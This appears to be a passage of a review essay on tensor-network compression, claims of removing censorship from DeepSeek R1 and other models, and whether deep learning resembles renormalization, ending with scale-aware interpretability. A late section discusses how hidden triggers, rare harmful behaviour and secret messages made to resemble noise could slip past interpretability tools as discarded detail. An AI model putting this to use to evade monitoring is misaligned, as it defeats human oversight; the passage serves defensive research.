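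They then computed the ordinary singular values of two trained matrices from the middle of the network. In the low-rank model and the chain with row digits first, the values dropped sharply at the maximum rank the format allows. In the other two formats, the singular values extended over all 768 dimensions. The shape of the spectrum therefore came largely from the format. The shape also didn't predict quality, because the low-rank model beat the paired chain despite having far fewer nonzero singular values.

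The same thing happened when they fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights. Updates written as a chain with row digits first had 32 sizeable singular values and averaged 71.3 per cent on eight common-sense tests. Paired-chain updates had 2,048 and averaged 70.1 per cent. LoRA, also limited to 32 singular values, scored 74.4 per cent, but it trained more than twice as many parameters as either chain.

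### Parameters saved and speed gained

Even as engineering, the savings are smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Tarasov and colleagues define the compression–realization gap as

ρ = (reduction in memory) / (gain in speed),

so a model that takes a quarter of the memory and runs twice as fast has a gap of 2. They split the gap into two factors. One compares the memory saved with the arithmetic saved, and the other compares the arithmetic saved with the time saved. The second factor is often large because graphics processors are built for single large matrix multiplications and handle a sequence of small contractions poorly.

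The compressed LLaMA-2 had 3.3 times fewer weights, but Tomut and colleagues report only a 25 per cent reduction in running time, so the speedup was about 2.5 times smaller than the reduction in weights. In Tarasov and colleagues' measurements, this gap depended strongly on how many texts the model processed at once. With 32 texts, a training pass took 67.1 milliseconds for the chain with row digits first and 86.0 for ordinary matrices. This speedup roughly matched the reduction in total weights, which was about 1.25 times. The paired chain's time was within 6 per cent of the ordinary model's. With a single text, every factorized model took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original, even after the software had optimized the sequence of operations.

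Minima, the 2026 compression pipeline, uses custom GPU code intended to close this gap. Its paper also mentions a follow-up evaluation of CompactifAI on Llama 3.1 8B that found large savings in energy and time. Such tests help show whether compression is useful in practice, but not whether it explains anything about the model.

### The claim about censorship in DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights that avoids or slants its answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. In November 2025, Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) announced a version with more than 300 billion fewer weights and no political censorship. The company says its tensor-network software let it "locate specific weights storing political topic restrictions", isolate them and remove them. It then put the model through an "extensive healing process" to restore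 accuracy.

If this were right, it would be the most impressive interpretability result in the field, because Multiverse Computing would have found where a huge model stores a particular behaviour and removed that behaviour without other damage. But the published evidence is thin. The company names six standard benchmarks on which the loss of accuracy was "minimal", without giving scores. It shows example outputs and says extensive tests found no remaining political censorship, but doesn't say how many questions the tests included or who judged the answers. Nor does it identify the weights involved or explain how it found them.

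The description also fits tensor truncation badly. Truncating a chain drops terms that are each spread over many entries of the matrix, so it changes nearly every weight a little rather than deleting individual weights. Picking out particular weights would require a further step that connects them to political answers, and the announcement doesn't describe one.

### Compression or retraining

The later retraining could explain the change by itself. The search company Perplexity had already removed R1's censorship by ordinary fine-tuning on factual answers, with no tensor networks. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary of that work, reports that Perplexity tested its model on 1,000 prompts, using people and AI models as judges. The original model censored about 85 per cent of the sensitive queries, and the retrained model censored none. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be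 undone, new research shows* describes another method, used by the company CTGT, which trained a new model on the outputs of a later DeepSeek model. Multiverse Computing hasn't said what its healing data contained. If the data included frank answers to political questions, the healed model would have learned to give such answers regardless of which weights the company had removed.

The company's later statements don't support a special role for compression either. In July 2026, Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) again claimed to have removed the specific weights responsible for such restrictions. The models had again been healed, but this time tensor networks weren't mentioned. Two months later, the company's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* presented a compressed version of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It listed that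 model's political restrictions, "none of which compression changes".

To reduce refusals in Quasar 1.1, the company used a separate method that acts on the model's activations while it runs, not on a tensor decomposition. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) describes the method and reports that the refusal signal was spread over many dimensions. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.2 refused 71 per cent of politically sensitive prompts, the previous Quasar model 64 per cent and the new one 41 per cent. The announcement nevertheless says that the restrictions "are gone". The company made the model smaller by pruning whole sub-networks, from 256 to 148 per layer, which it calls "quantum-inspired expert selection".

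R1 could still differ from GLM-5.2, and the company may have unpublished evidence. A convincing test would separate compression from healing by compressing one copy of R1 without healing it, healing an uncompressed copy on the same data, and asking both the same political questions. It would also delete the supposed censorship weights from the original model, without retraining, and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random weights. If only the targeted deletion changed the political answers, and it left other answers unchanged, the company would have located weights specific to the censorship. Showing that tensor networks were needed would also require comparing them with ordinary methods of finding those weights.

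## Is deep learning a form of renormalization?

Since 2013, several physicists have argued that deep networks perform renormalization, with each layer averaging out some of the detail in the layer below. If they are right, the theory of relevant and irrelevant quantities might explain which features a trained network keeps.

### From MERA to a learning algorithm

*Deep learning and the renormalization group* (Bény, 2013) compares a network's depth with the scale at which one observes a physical system. Bény started from MERA, the layered tensor network whose tensors remove short-range correlation and then merge neighbouring indices. MERA describes quantum states, so he replaced its tensors with stochastic maps, which are rules for drawing some random variables given others. The resulting model starts with a few coarse variables and adds finer ones layer by layer. If the number of variables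 doubles at each layer, a model of 1,024 sites on a line needs about ten layers. Each layer can create correlations only at its own scale, so depth corresponds to scale by construction.

Bény proposed a way to train this model but reported no experiments. He also pointed out where the comparison with image recognition fails. A physical system usually has a local Hamiltonian, an energy function made up of a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring sites. He thought the distribution of natural images probably doesn't have one, so short-range correlations between pixels wouldn't determine the long-range ones.

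### Restricted Boltzmann machines and variational renormalization

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made a stronger claim about networks that people already used. These were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which appeared earlier as a way to store quantum amplitudes but here represent probabilities. The visible units v hold the data, the hidden units h hold features, and every unit is +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement is

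E(v,h) = Σ b_j h_j + Σ v_i w_ij h_j + Σ c_i v_i,

and its probability is p(v,h) = e^(−E(v,h)) / Z_E, where Z_E makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over h gives the machine's distribution p(v). Training adjusts b, w and c to bring p(v) close to the distribution of the data, P(v), by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The hidden values then become the data for the next machine in the stack.

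Variational renormalization, which the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced, also couples visible spins to hidden ones. Suppose the original spins have a Hamiltonian H(v), so that P(v) = e^(−H(v)) / Z. The physicist chooses a function T(v,h) that links them to a smaller set of coarse spins, and sums over the originals:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

H′ is the Hamiltonian of the coarse system. The step is exact if T satisfies the trace condition,

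Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v.

In that case e^T is the probability of each coarse arrangement given the fine one. For the majority rule on three-by-three blocks of spins, for example, e^T is 1 for the arrangement of majority signs and 0 for all others. The trace condition also guarantees that the coarse system has the same free energy, −ln Z, as the original. Physicists usually can't carry out this step exactly, so they give T adjustable parameters and choose the values that keep the two free energies as close as possible.

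### The mapping step by step

Mehta and Schwab connect the two procedures by defining

T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h),

where H is now the Hamiltonian of the training data. The rest takes four steps:

1. Substitute this T into the formula for H′. H(v) cancels, which leaves e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)).
2. The right-hand side is Z_E p(h), so the coarse Hamiltonian describes the machine's own distribution over its hidden units.
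3. Sum e^T over h instead. The result is (Z_E / Z) × p(v) / P(v).
4. This equals 1 for every v exactly when p(v) = P(v), provided that Z_E = Z, which one can arrange by adding a constant to E.

A machine that reproduces its data perfectly therefore satisfies the trace condition, and its rule for choosing hidden units from visible ones has the form of an exact renormalization step. The first two steps hold for any energy function, so the trace condition is the only substantive requirement. Real machines don't fit their data perfectly, and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the two procedures then use different approximations, since one compares free energies and the other compares whole distributions.

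Even a perfect fit leaves the coarse-graining rule undetermined. Take two visible spins that prefer to agree with strength K, and one hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and no biases. The fit is exact whenever

tanh w₁ tanh w₂ = tanh K.

For K = 1, one solution is w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.34 (up to a change of sign in both). When the two spins agree, the hidden unit matches them more than 99 per cent of the time, and when they differ, it takes either value with equal probability. This amounts to a majority rule. As w₁ becomes very large and w₂ approaches 1, the hidden unit instead copies the first spin, which is the rule used earlier for spins on a line, where one spin from each pair is kept. There are infinitely many solutions in between. Adding another hidden unit with all its weights at zero would also leave the fit perfect, although that unit would be pure noise.

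### Blocks in a network trained on the Ising model

Mehta and Schwab illustrated the mapping with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which neighbouring spins tend to align. For spins on a line, they constructed a deep network by hand, without training it, in which each layer discards every other spin.

Mehta and Schwab trained a network on square grids of 40 by 40 spins at a temperature about 8 per cent above the critical point. Its layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit connected mainly to a compact patch of spins, and the patches were larger in higher layers. Images reconstructed from just the 25 top units still resembled the originals in their large-scale features. Mehta and Schwab hadn't given the network any information about which spins were neighbours, so they found the patches surprising and suggested that the network was "self-organizing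 to implement block spin renormalization".

However, the blocks have a less surprising explanation. Training included an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, set strong enough to prevent every hidden unit from connecting to every visible one. Nearby spins in an Ising magnet are the most strongly correlated, so a unit that can keep only a few connections works best when they go to neighbouring spins. The patches would be expected to grow in deeper layers anyway, because a unit that combines several patches covers a larger area than any one of them. Showing renormalization would also require checking that the interactions between hidden units change from layer to layer as the theory predicts, which this experiment didn't do.

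### The dispute over what the mapping proves

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), objected that matching free energies don't guarantee matching distributions. For example, suppose a spin x is equally likely to be +1 or −1, with a weight of 1 for each value, so the weights add up to Z = 2. Now add an unrelated spin x′, and give each of the two arrangements with x = +1 a weight of ¾ and each of the two with x = −1 a weight of ¼. The weights still add up to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but x is +1 three quarters of the time.

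Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that the mathematics was correct but did not address their argument. Their mapping requires the trace condition, which is stronger than equal free energies. The one-spin example violates this condition because the sum over x′ is 1.5 for x = +1 and 0.5 for x = −1. They attributed part of the misunderstanding to a typographical error in the original paper that presented the two conditions as equivalent.

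Lin and colleagues answered that the trace condition isn't enough either, since any two systems that don't interact satisfy it. By that condition alone, one could call either system a renormalized version of the other. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, made the same point mathematically. They multiplied the separate distributions of the visible and hidden units to get a joint distribution that satisfies the equations of the mapping, even though its hidden units contain no information about the visible ones.

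Lin and colleagues object more broadly that unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, doesn't specify in advance which features matter. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet has already decided that large-scale quantities such as its magnetization matter and that small-scale detail is noise. Lin and colleagues therefore regard renormalization as a special case of supervised learning, where labels or a stated goal determine what counts as a feature. They make an exception for MERA, because its built-in structure means that any fitted model can be interpreted as a renormalization flow.

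They also argue that depth helps because many processes generate data in a sequence of simple steps, which a deep network can reverse one at a time. In one of their theorems, multiplying 32 numbers takes more than 4 billion neurons in a network with one hidden layer but about 160 in a deep one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) replies that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work, and looks for the answer in correlations in the data.

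Mehta and Schwab therefore established a formal correspondence, in which a hidden-variable model that fits its data perfectly obeys the equations of an exact variational renormalization step. They didn't show that training produces a step that discards small-scale detail. The review *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) credits them with more, describing the mapping as "a very rigorous framework" for explaining how deep networks learn.

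### A flow towards the critical point

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, used the temperature of the Ising model to test whether trained machines behave like renormalization. Renormalization drives the temperature away from its critical value of about 2.27, so a magnet slightly hotter than that looks hotter still after each step, and a slightly colder one looks colder.

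They trained restricted Boltzmann machines on arrangements of 10 by 10 spins. To produce a flow, they used the machine to generate hidden values from an arrangement, then new visible values from the hidden ones, repeating this up to 1,000 times. A separate network, trained on labelled examples, estimated the temperature at each stage. The number of repetitions serves as the scale.

| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Direction of the flow |
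|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | towards the critical temperature |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | past the critical temperature, then hotter |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | towards high temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | towards low temperature |

In the machines with no more hidden units than visible ones, the flow ran in the opposite direction to renormalization. It still approached the critical temperature when Iso and colleagues removed the two temperatures closest to it from the training data. They conjecture that critical arrangements attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size and so combine features from all temperatures. They also suggest that machines with too many hidden units learn the noise typical of high temperatures.

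Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Alternating between hidden and visible values is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw examples from a restricted Boltzmann machine. In the long run, it produces arrangements from the machine's distribution, whatever the starting point. A machine trained only on hot magnets should therefore drift towards hot arrangements, and one trained only on cold magnets towards cold ones. The flow shows what the machine has learned to generate, but it involves no coarse-graining because the number of spins never falls.

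Even whether the flow reaches the critical temperature is uncertain, because the network that estimates the temperature was trained on real Ising arrangements and has to assign a temperature to any arrangement, even if it isn't Ising-like. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models* (2020) argues that these temperature estimates can't reliably show whether a machine has learned the scale-free structure of the critical point.

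### Correlations and temperature from layer to layer

De Mello Koch and colleagues tested how correlations fall with distance, which is more demanding than testing average temperature. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls as r^(−1/4). Correlations of a second quantity, built from the product of each spin with its neighbours, fall much faster, as r^(−2), and are therefore more sensitive to small-scale structure. Arrangements from the machine's flow reproduced the slow decay but not the fast one, so they were correct only at large scales. Ordinary simulations on grids of the same size gave both exponents correctly, so the small grid doesn't explain the failure.

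They then tested Mehta and Schwab's proposal that each layer is one step of renormalization. In a stack with 1,024, 256 and 64 units, hidden units again correlated mainly with compact patches of spins, much as block averages do. They mention no L1 penalty in the training, which supports the view that the blocks come from the data. But a single machine that went directly from 1,024 units to 64 showed similar patches, so the pattern doesn't depend on depth. On a larger grid, some hidden units correlated with several separate patches, which block averaging wouldn't produce.

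The clearest disagreement was in temperature. Three steps of real block averaging gave temperatures of roughly 2.3, 4.8 and 11, about doubling each time. In a stack of three machines given arrangements at or below the critical temperature, the measured temperature jumped at one layer and stayed the same at the next. With hotter arrangements, it fell between the last two layers. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that these differences cast doubt on equating layers with renormalization steps, although they find the similarities encouraging.

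Other experiments on magnets count against a general equivalence. *Short sighted deep learning* (2020) extended the comparison to spins that interact over long distances, and found that the trained machine's flow no longer reproduced even the slow decay. *Deep Learning the Ising Model Near Criticality* (Morningstar and Melko, 2017) compared how accurately deep and shallow generative networks reproduced the magnet's energy and its fluctuations. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of units in the first hidden layer. If depth helped by carrying out renormalization, one would most expect to see a benefit in the Ising model near its critical point.

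### Networks that renormalize for physicists

Ordinary training has no rule for which variables are relevant. Koch-Janusz and Ringel supplied one in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017). They divided a system into a small block, a buffer around it, and the environment beyond. They then trained a network to choose coarse variables for the block that share as much mutual information as possible with the environment. Neighbouring spins share much short-range detail, so the buffer separates the block from the environment to ensure that a variable scores well only if it carries information about distant parts of the system.

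This rule can give a very different answer from fitting the data. If a block contains a strongly fluctuating pair of spins that don't affect anything outside it, a restricted Boltzmann machine has to represent the pair to reproduce the block, while the mutual-information rule leaves it out. For the Ising model, the mutual-information method found the familiar block spins, and repeating the procedure gave a good estimate of a critical exponent, which describes how the system behaves near its critical point. The method also found the right large-scale variables for a model of dimers, rods that cover pairs of neighbouring sites, where simple averaging would fail.

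More recently, Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, trained a network to learn coarse-graining steps for continuous fields that discard no information. The network learned the known rule of keeping every other site in a one-dimensional model and located a critical point in a two-dimensional one. Both studies use neural networks to do physics, and scale has its usual physical meaning of distance on a grid. Their success is not evidence that a network trained to classify images or predict text performs renormalization.

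### Depth as a flow in wide networks

A better-defined version of the idea follows the statistics of a network's activity from layer to layer, without claiming that layers average over blocks. Roberts and Yaida develop it in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a book based on work with Boris Hanin. The layer number corresponds to scale, and averaging over all the neurons in earlier layers corresponds to averaging out fine detail.

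Consider a network of rectifiers with n neurons per layer and random weights of variance C/n. If n is very large, the total input to each neuron follows a Gaussian distribution with some variance K. The rectifier sets half of these values to zero, so the variance in the next layer is

K′ = (C/2) K.

With C = 1.8, the variance falls to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value after 50 layers, and with C = 2.2 it grows more than a hundredfold. It stays constant only at C = 2, so this value is the counterpart of a critical point. The similarity between two inputs also flows from layer to layer. At C = 2, the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs is about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers, and it keeps rising towards 1. A very deep random network therefore gradually loses the distinction between its inputs.

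In a network of finite width, the distribution isn't exactly Gaussian, and the deviations grow roughly in proportion to depth divided by width. That ratio is 0.05 for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. Roberts and Yaida treat these deviations much as physicists treat weak interactions between particles, and extend the calculation to networks during training.

This passes the test of prediction, because it shows how to choose starting weights that let signals travel through many layers. But the formula for K′ can be derived from the variance of a sum, without any renormalization theory. It also describes an average over many random networks, so it doesn't identify what a particular trained network has learned.

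Similar curves can also arise in systems with little else in common. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) measured relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) in Ising models under renormalization and in random networks of increasing depth. In both, it rose steadily and then levelled off. But the measure wasn't sensitive to either system's critical point, so we can learn little from the resemblance about the feature that makes renormalization useful.

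### Other choices of scale

Field theory offers a way to define renormalization without using layers. One treats a network's output as a field, a quantity with a value at every possible input, and considers the distribution of such fields over many random networks. Infinitely wide networks correspond to fields without interactions, and finite width introduces interactions. In 2022, Erbin, Lahoche and Samary showed that changing the standard deviation of the random weights acts as a renormalization flow, in which the standard deviation serves as the scale. They noted that a network's inputs may have no natural notion of nearness, which physicists take for granted with fields in space.

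*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies a related approach to learning curves, which show how error falls as the amount of training data grows. Here scale corresponds to how much a pattern in the data varies, and each renormalization step averages out the remaining patterns that vary least. The paper connects fixed points of this flow to the power laws that learning curves often follow. Unlike the claims about Boltzmann machines, this theory predicts a measurable property of trained networks, which is how much they learn from a given amount of data. But a learning curve doesn't show which features a network uses.

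In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), the closest counterpart of scale is training time. The paper divides training into a fast phase, when the network fits its examples, and a slower one, when it discards unnecessary detail. It compares the slow phase to renormalization but leaves open whether renormalization could play an active part in it. To settle that, researchers would need to specify which quantities the network averages out and show that the remaining ones change as a renormalization calculation predicts. Other researchers have set aside whether networks renormalize by themselves and use renormalization theory to guide the design of interpretability tools.

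## Renormalization as a guide to building interpretability tools

Renormalization theory could help people interpret networks even if networks only loosely resemble physical systems. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calls for tools that describe a network at a chosen level of detail and give an upper limit on how much the omitted detail could matter. Current tools don't provide this limit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may reconstruct a model's activations well, but the size of its error doesn't show whether the missing part could ever cause harmful behaviour.

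The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It doesn't claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory, and the expected relationship is "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence". The hope is that renormalization will suggest how to build better tools and how they might fail.

### Implicit and explicit renormalization

Greenspan and colleagues say a network performs implicit renormalization when it coarse-grains its data during training or use. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Adding noise to an image erases texture first and overall shapes later, so the noise level is a natural scale. The network learns to restore these features in reverse order. They acknowledge that the parallel with renormalization is incomplete, because diffusion acts on individual samples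 and doesn't track how the interactions in a physical system change with scale.

An analyst applies explicit renormalization to a trained network. Clustering neurons, keeping only the leading principal components and training an SAE all replace many internal variables with fewer, and each method has its own cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the cutoff should match the finest structure the network has learned. They admit that there is much less work on explicit renormalization, although it is the kind that would produce tools.

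They ask three questions about any proposed scheme: how it coarse-grains the network, what description this produces, and why that description matters for interpretability. To answer them, a researcher must specify a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, a quantity to preserve (the observable), and a tolerance for error. The scheme should then produce a smaller set of features, rank them by relevance to the observable, and bound the influence of everything it leaves out.

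The bound depends on separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary without noticeably changing the coarse behaviour. Engineers rely on this when they design a bridge without tracking its atoms. For a network, the bound would guarantee that no change confined to the discarded directions can move the observable by more than ε.

### The "scientist" feature

A small SAE may have one feature for "scientist", while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this feature splitting to quantities in physics that look identical at low resolution and separate at higher resolution. But any clustering method produces finer groups when it is allowed more groups, so splitting alone isn't evidence of renormalization.

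A made-up example shows what else is needed. Suppose each of the three features raises the model's score for certain next words, and we replace them with a single "scientist" feature that has their average effect:

| Next word | Einstein | Turing | Goeppert-Mayer | Combined | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "discovered" | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| "relativity" | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

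The grouping is the same in both rows, but the differences between the scientists are negligible only for "discovered". The scheme therefore has to specify the relevant quantity. Besides the list of groups, the coarse-graining rule should give the combined feature's effect and the leftover variance, which is about 0.007 for "discovered" and 2 for "relativity". Repeating the step, perhaps by merging "scientist" and "composer" into "famous person", should change these numbers in a way the theory predicts.

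The scale is the hardest part to supply. Greenspan and colleagues say that individual settings such as SAE size are not the scales they have in mind, although dictionary size is the obvious candidate. SAEs of different sizes normally come from separate training runs, so no rule connects the features of one to those of another.

The evidence on splitting also suggests that SAE features are poor building blocks for such a rule. Greenspan and colleagues cite findings that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and that some features undergo absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. The general feature is then no longer the sum of the specific features under it. For example, a "scientist" feature might be inactive when the text mentions Einstein.

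Matryoshka SAEs, designed partly to address this problem, train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The smaller dictionaries learn coarse features, and finer features appear in the larger ones. The matching pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain as much as possible of what remains unexplained, and it also tends to pick coarse features first. Greenspan and colleagues take this agreement between the two designs as evidence that networks organize features from coarse to fine.

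However, both methods favor features that explain a lot with limited capacity, and broad features usually do, so the order could come from the methods themselves. Running both on artificial activations with the same correlations but no hierarchy would help distinguish the explanations.

### Renormalizing a very wide network

*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) contains the most concrete mathematics. It covers networks so wide that, over random choices of weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′, and it determines the whole process.

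Every output function is a weighted sum of fixed patterns φ_k(x), the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ_k, which is the variance of its weight before the network has seen any data. If y_k is the weight of pattern k in the function to be learned, then after about n training examples the average prediction has the weight

f_k = λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/n) × y_k,

where σ² is the assumed variance of the noise in the training labels, known as the ridge parameter. The network learns patterns with λ_k well above σ²/n almost completely, and patterns far below it hardly at all.

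This formula ignores the influence of the patterns on one another. To include it, Howard and colleagues remove the unlearnable patterns in thin slices, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. They average over the possible weights of each slice, a step that physicists call integrating out. The removed patterns still contribute to the output at each training example, but the network can't tell these contributions from noise. Under the assumption that the patterns' values across the data are themselves roughly Gaussian, the result is simple:

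σ²_new = σ² + c,

where c is the sum of the removed eigenvalues. The process stops at the first learnable pattern, so the amount of data sets the cutoff.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, σ² = 0.5, and 10,000 patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 each. Removing them all adds 1 to σ² and changes how much of the other patterns the network is predicted to learn:

| Eigenvalue | Share learned with σ² = 0.5 | Share learned with σ² = 1.5 |
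|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 0.7% |

Each removed pattern is negligible by itself, but together they change the pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 from mostly learned to mostly unlearned. Simply deleting the small eigenvalues would miss this effect, which renormalization captures by changing a single number.

The method also reproduces a known result about learning curves. If the eigenvalues fall as k^−(1+α) and the labels contain no noise, all the effective noise comes from removed patterns. The number of learnable patterns then grows in proportion to n, and the error falls as n^−α. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is at the edge of where their approximation holds.

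When the patterns aren't Gaussian, the noise added by the removed ones can vary with the input, so the ridge parameter depends on the input too. Howard and colleagues tested this on a model with only two patterns, x and x² − 1, for a single Gaussian input x. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Removing x² − 1 gives more weight to inputs where that pattern is small, and the theory then predicts a slightly negative slope. Simulations with 100 examples showed the predicted trend. With the paper's settings the slope is at most 0.03 in size, which the team calls a rather small effect.

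### Why this is far from feature learning

In this limit, the architecture and the distribution of inputs determine the patterns φ_k before training begins. Training only sets their weights, so the network never creates a feature such as "scientist" in response to its task. The theory also averages over many networks and datasets, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has one network. Howard and colleagues say their approach could be extended to finite-width networks, where the patterns interact, but leave that to future work.

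The removed patterns also differ from what an interpretability tool would remove. Howard and colleagues discard patterns that the network failed to learn, whereas an SAE or a clustering method discards fine structure that the network did learn and that may affect its behaviour. A bound for the unlearned patterns therefore doesn't apply to this fine structure.

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, which presents a later theory of learning curves, adds the rescaling step that Howard and colleagues left out. This step renumbers the remaining patterns to fill the original range, which makes it possible to see which terms in the description have grown. The theory also allows weak interactions between patterns, which can come from finite network width or a different loss function.

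In physics, such a term usually grows or shrinks at one definite rate. Here the interactions connect patterns at any distance in the ordering, and the paper can give only a range of rates, which it calls a scaling interval. With the settings from one of its examples, the interaction grows by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 each time the number of remaining patterns halves.

In this theory, every interaction grows under coarse-graining unless its formula explicitly suppresses the finer patterns, so fine detail does not generally fade away. Large datasets still make networks behave more simply, because more data makes more patterns learnable. Coarse-graining then stops sooner, and the interactions grow less.

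### Does a network have a natural scale?

The argument for guarantees rests on three premises. The most basic is that networks have a natural scale along which to discard detail. In a magnet, that scale is distance. For networks, researchers have proposed the eigenvalues of a kernel, the noise level, the length of a stretch of text and the depth of a layer. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) instead puts the cutoff on the space of inputs. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* acknowledges that there is no precise notion of scale for data or models.

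Researchers disagree about which end of the scale is coarse. For Howard and colleagues, the coarse description contains the patterns that a network can learn. Bayesian renormalization treats removing data as coarse-graining, so its coarse end is a random network that has learned nothing.

Greenspan and colleagues reply that in physics, different renormalization schemes often lead to the same large-scale theory. But that happens because many physical systems flow to the same fixed point, and they don't expect this to hold for neural networks in general. The case for a natural scale is strongest for diffusion models, because their designers built one in, while it is still a conjecture that language models have one.

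### Does the discarded detail stay small?

As with the 10,000 weak patterns, many small effects can add up to a large one. Renormalization can account for their average effect, but a worst-case guarantee also has to cover unusual combinations. Suppose 10,000 discarded directions can each move an output up or down by 0.001. The total change is typically about 0.1 if the signs are random, but 10 if an attacker makes them all agree.

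Greenspan and colleagues would prefer a bound that strictly limits every discarded component, but they concede in a footnote that the bound they think is reasonably achievable is probabilistic. Their paper's title implies the strict kind. The difference between the two matters most when someone is trying to exploit the network.

They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. In a simple model of a magnet, for example, the magnetization m minimizes the energy −m² + um⁴, which gives m = 1/√(2u). Reducing u from 0.5 to 0.005 raises m from 1 to 10, and setting u to zero leaves no minimum, so the um⁴ term is essential even when u is tiny.

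### Is harmful behaviour ever fine detail?

Discarded detail that is small on average might still include rare harmful behaviour. We can check this with the Gaussian-process formula. A pattern that is active on one input in a million, with a variance of 1 when active, has an eigenvalue of 10^−6, its average variance over all inputs. With 100 million training examples and σ² = 1, the threshold is 10^−8, so the network learns about 99 per cent of the pattern from about 100 examples that contain it.

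An analyst who discarded every pattern with an eigenvalue below 10^−5 would remove this one and add only about a millionth to the average squared error. But on the rare inputs where the pattern is active, the error could be as large as the behaviour. A hidden trigger, like the black diamond that tensor similarity helped to detect, would look like fine detail for the same reason. Secret messages in apparently random text, which Greenspan and colleagues list among their concerns, would be even harder to detect because their author designs them to resemble noise.

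This premise would be unnecessary if the bound on discarded detail held for every input, because the discarded detail could not then contain a trigger. Choosing the harmful behaviour itself as the observable would also help, because anything that contributes to it would rank as relevant. But the analyst would then have to know which behaviour to look for, so the argument is weakest for rare, unknown behaviour, which is the reason worst-case guarantees are attractive.

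### Objections and replies

The group had made its case earlier in a forum post, *Renormalization Redux*, which drew on quantum field theory. In reply to a reader, the group explained that it was borrowing the statistical methods and wasn't proposing anything quantum.

The same reader asked whether the approach assumes that a network is fairly uniform, like a gas. Could field theory go beyond a tiger's overall thermodynamics and identify its tissues, given chemical measurements from every point in its body but with their positions shuffled? This is a good question because circuits in a trained network may be as specialized as organs, and averaging over them would destroy the structure a researcher wants to find.

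One author replied that they want to go beyond uniform systems, and compared the task to studying impurities in a metal. Physicists can model the few nearest impurities individually and treat distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, a researcher might explain a behaviour by a few specific circuits and use renormalization only for the background. This is more plausible than renormalizing a whole network, but the researcher still has to find the circuits by other means and decide which ones count as near.

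Researchers who explain part of a model usually report the size of the unexplained remainder. As a modest first step, the author suggested that they also measure its correlations and model it as Gaussian noise, which would show whether it contains further structure. In the same reply, the author warned that Gaussian models capture only correlations, and called it "a big accident" that such methods can learn MNIST digits. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on language models.

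A field theorist pointed out that the post didn't specify its regulator, the device that keeps a calculation finite, such as a shortest allowed distance. The 2026 paper discusses cutoffs at length but doesn't specify one for any particular network.

### An experiment that would count as success

Greenspan and colleagues propose starting with a toy model of renormalization, using artificial data with a known hierarchy, and then building a general tool that might eventually outperform SAEs. The early pieces they mention include code for generating hierarchical datasets, a candidate scale based on how text is divided into tokens, and a forthcoming SAE design for hierarchical features, though none of these yet provides a guarantee.

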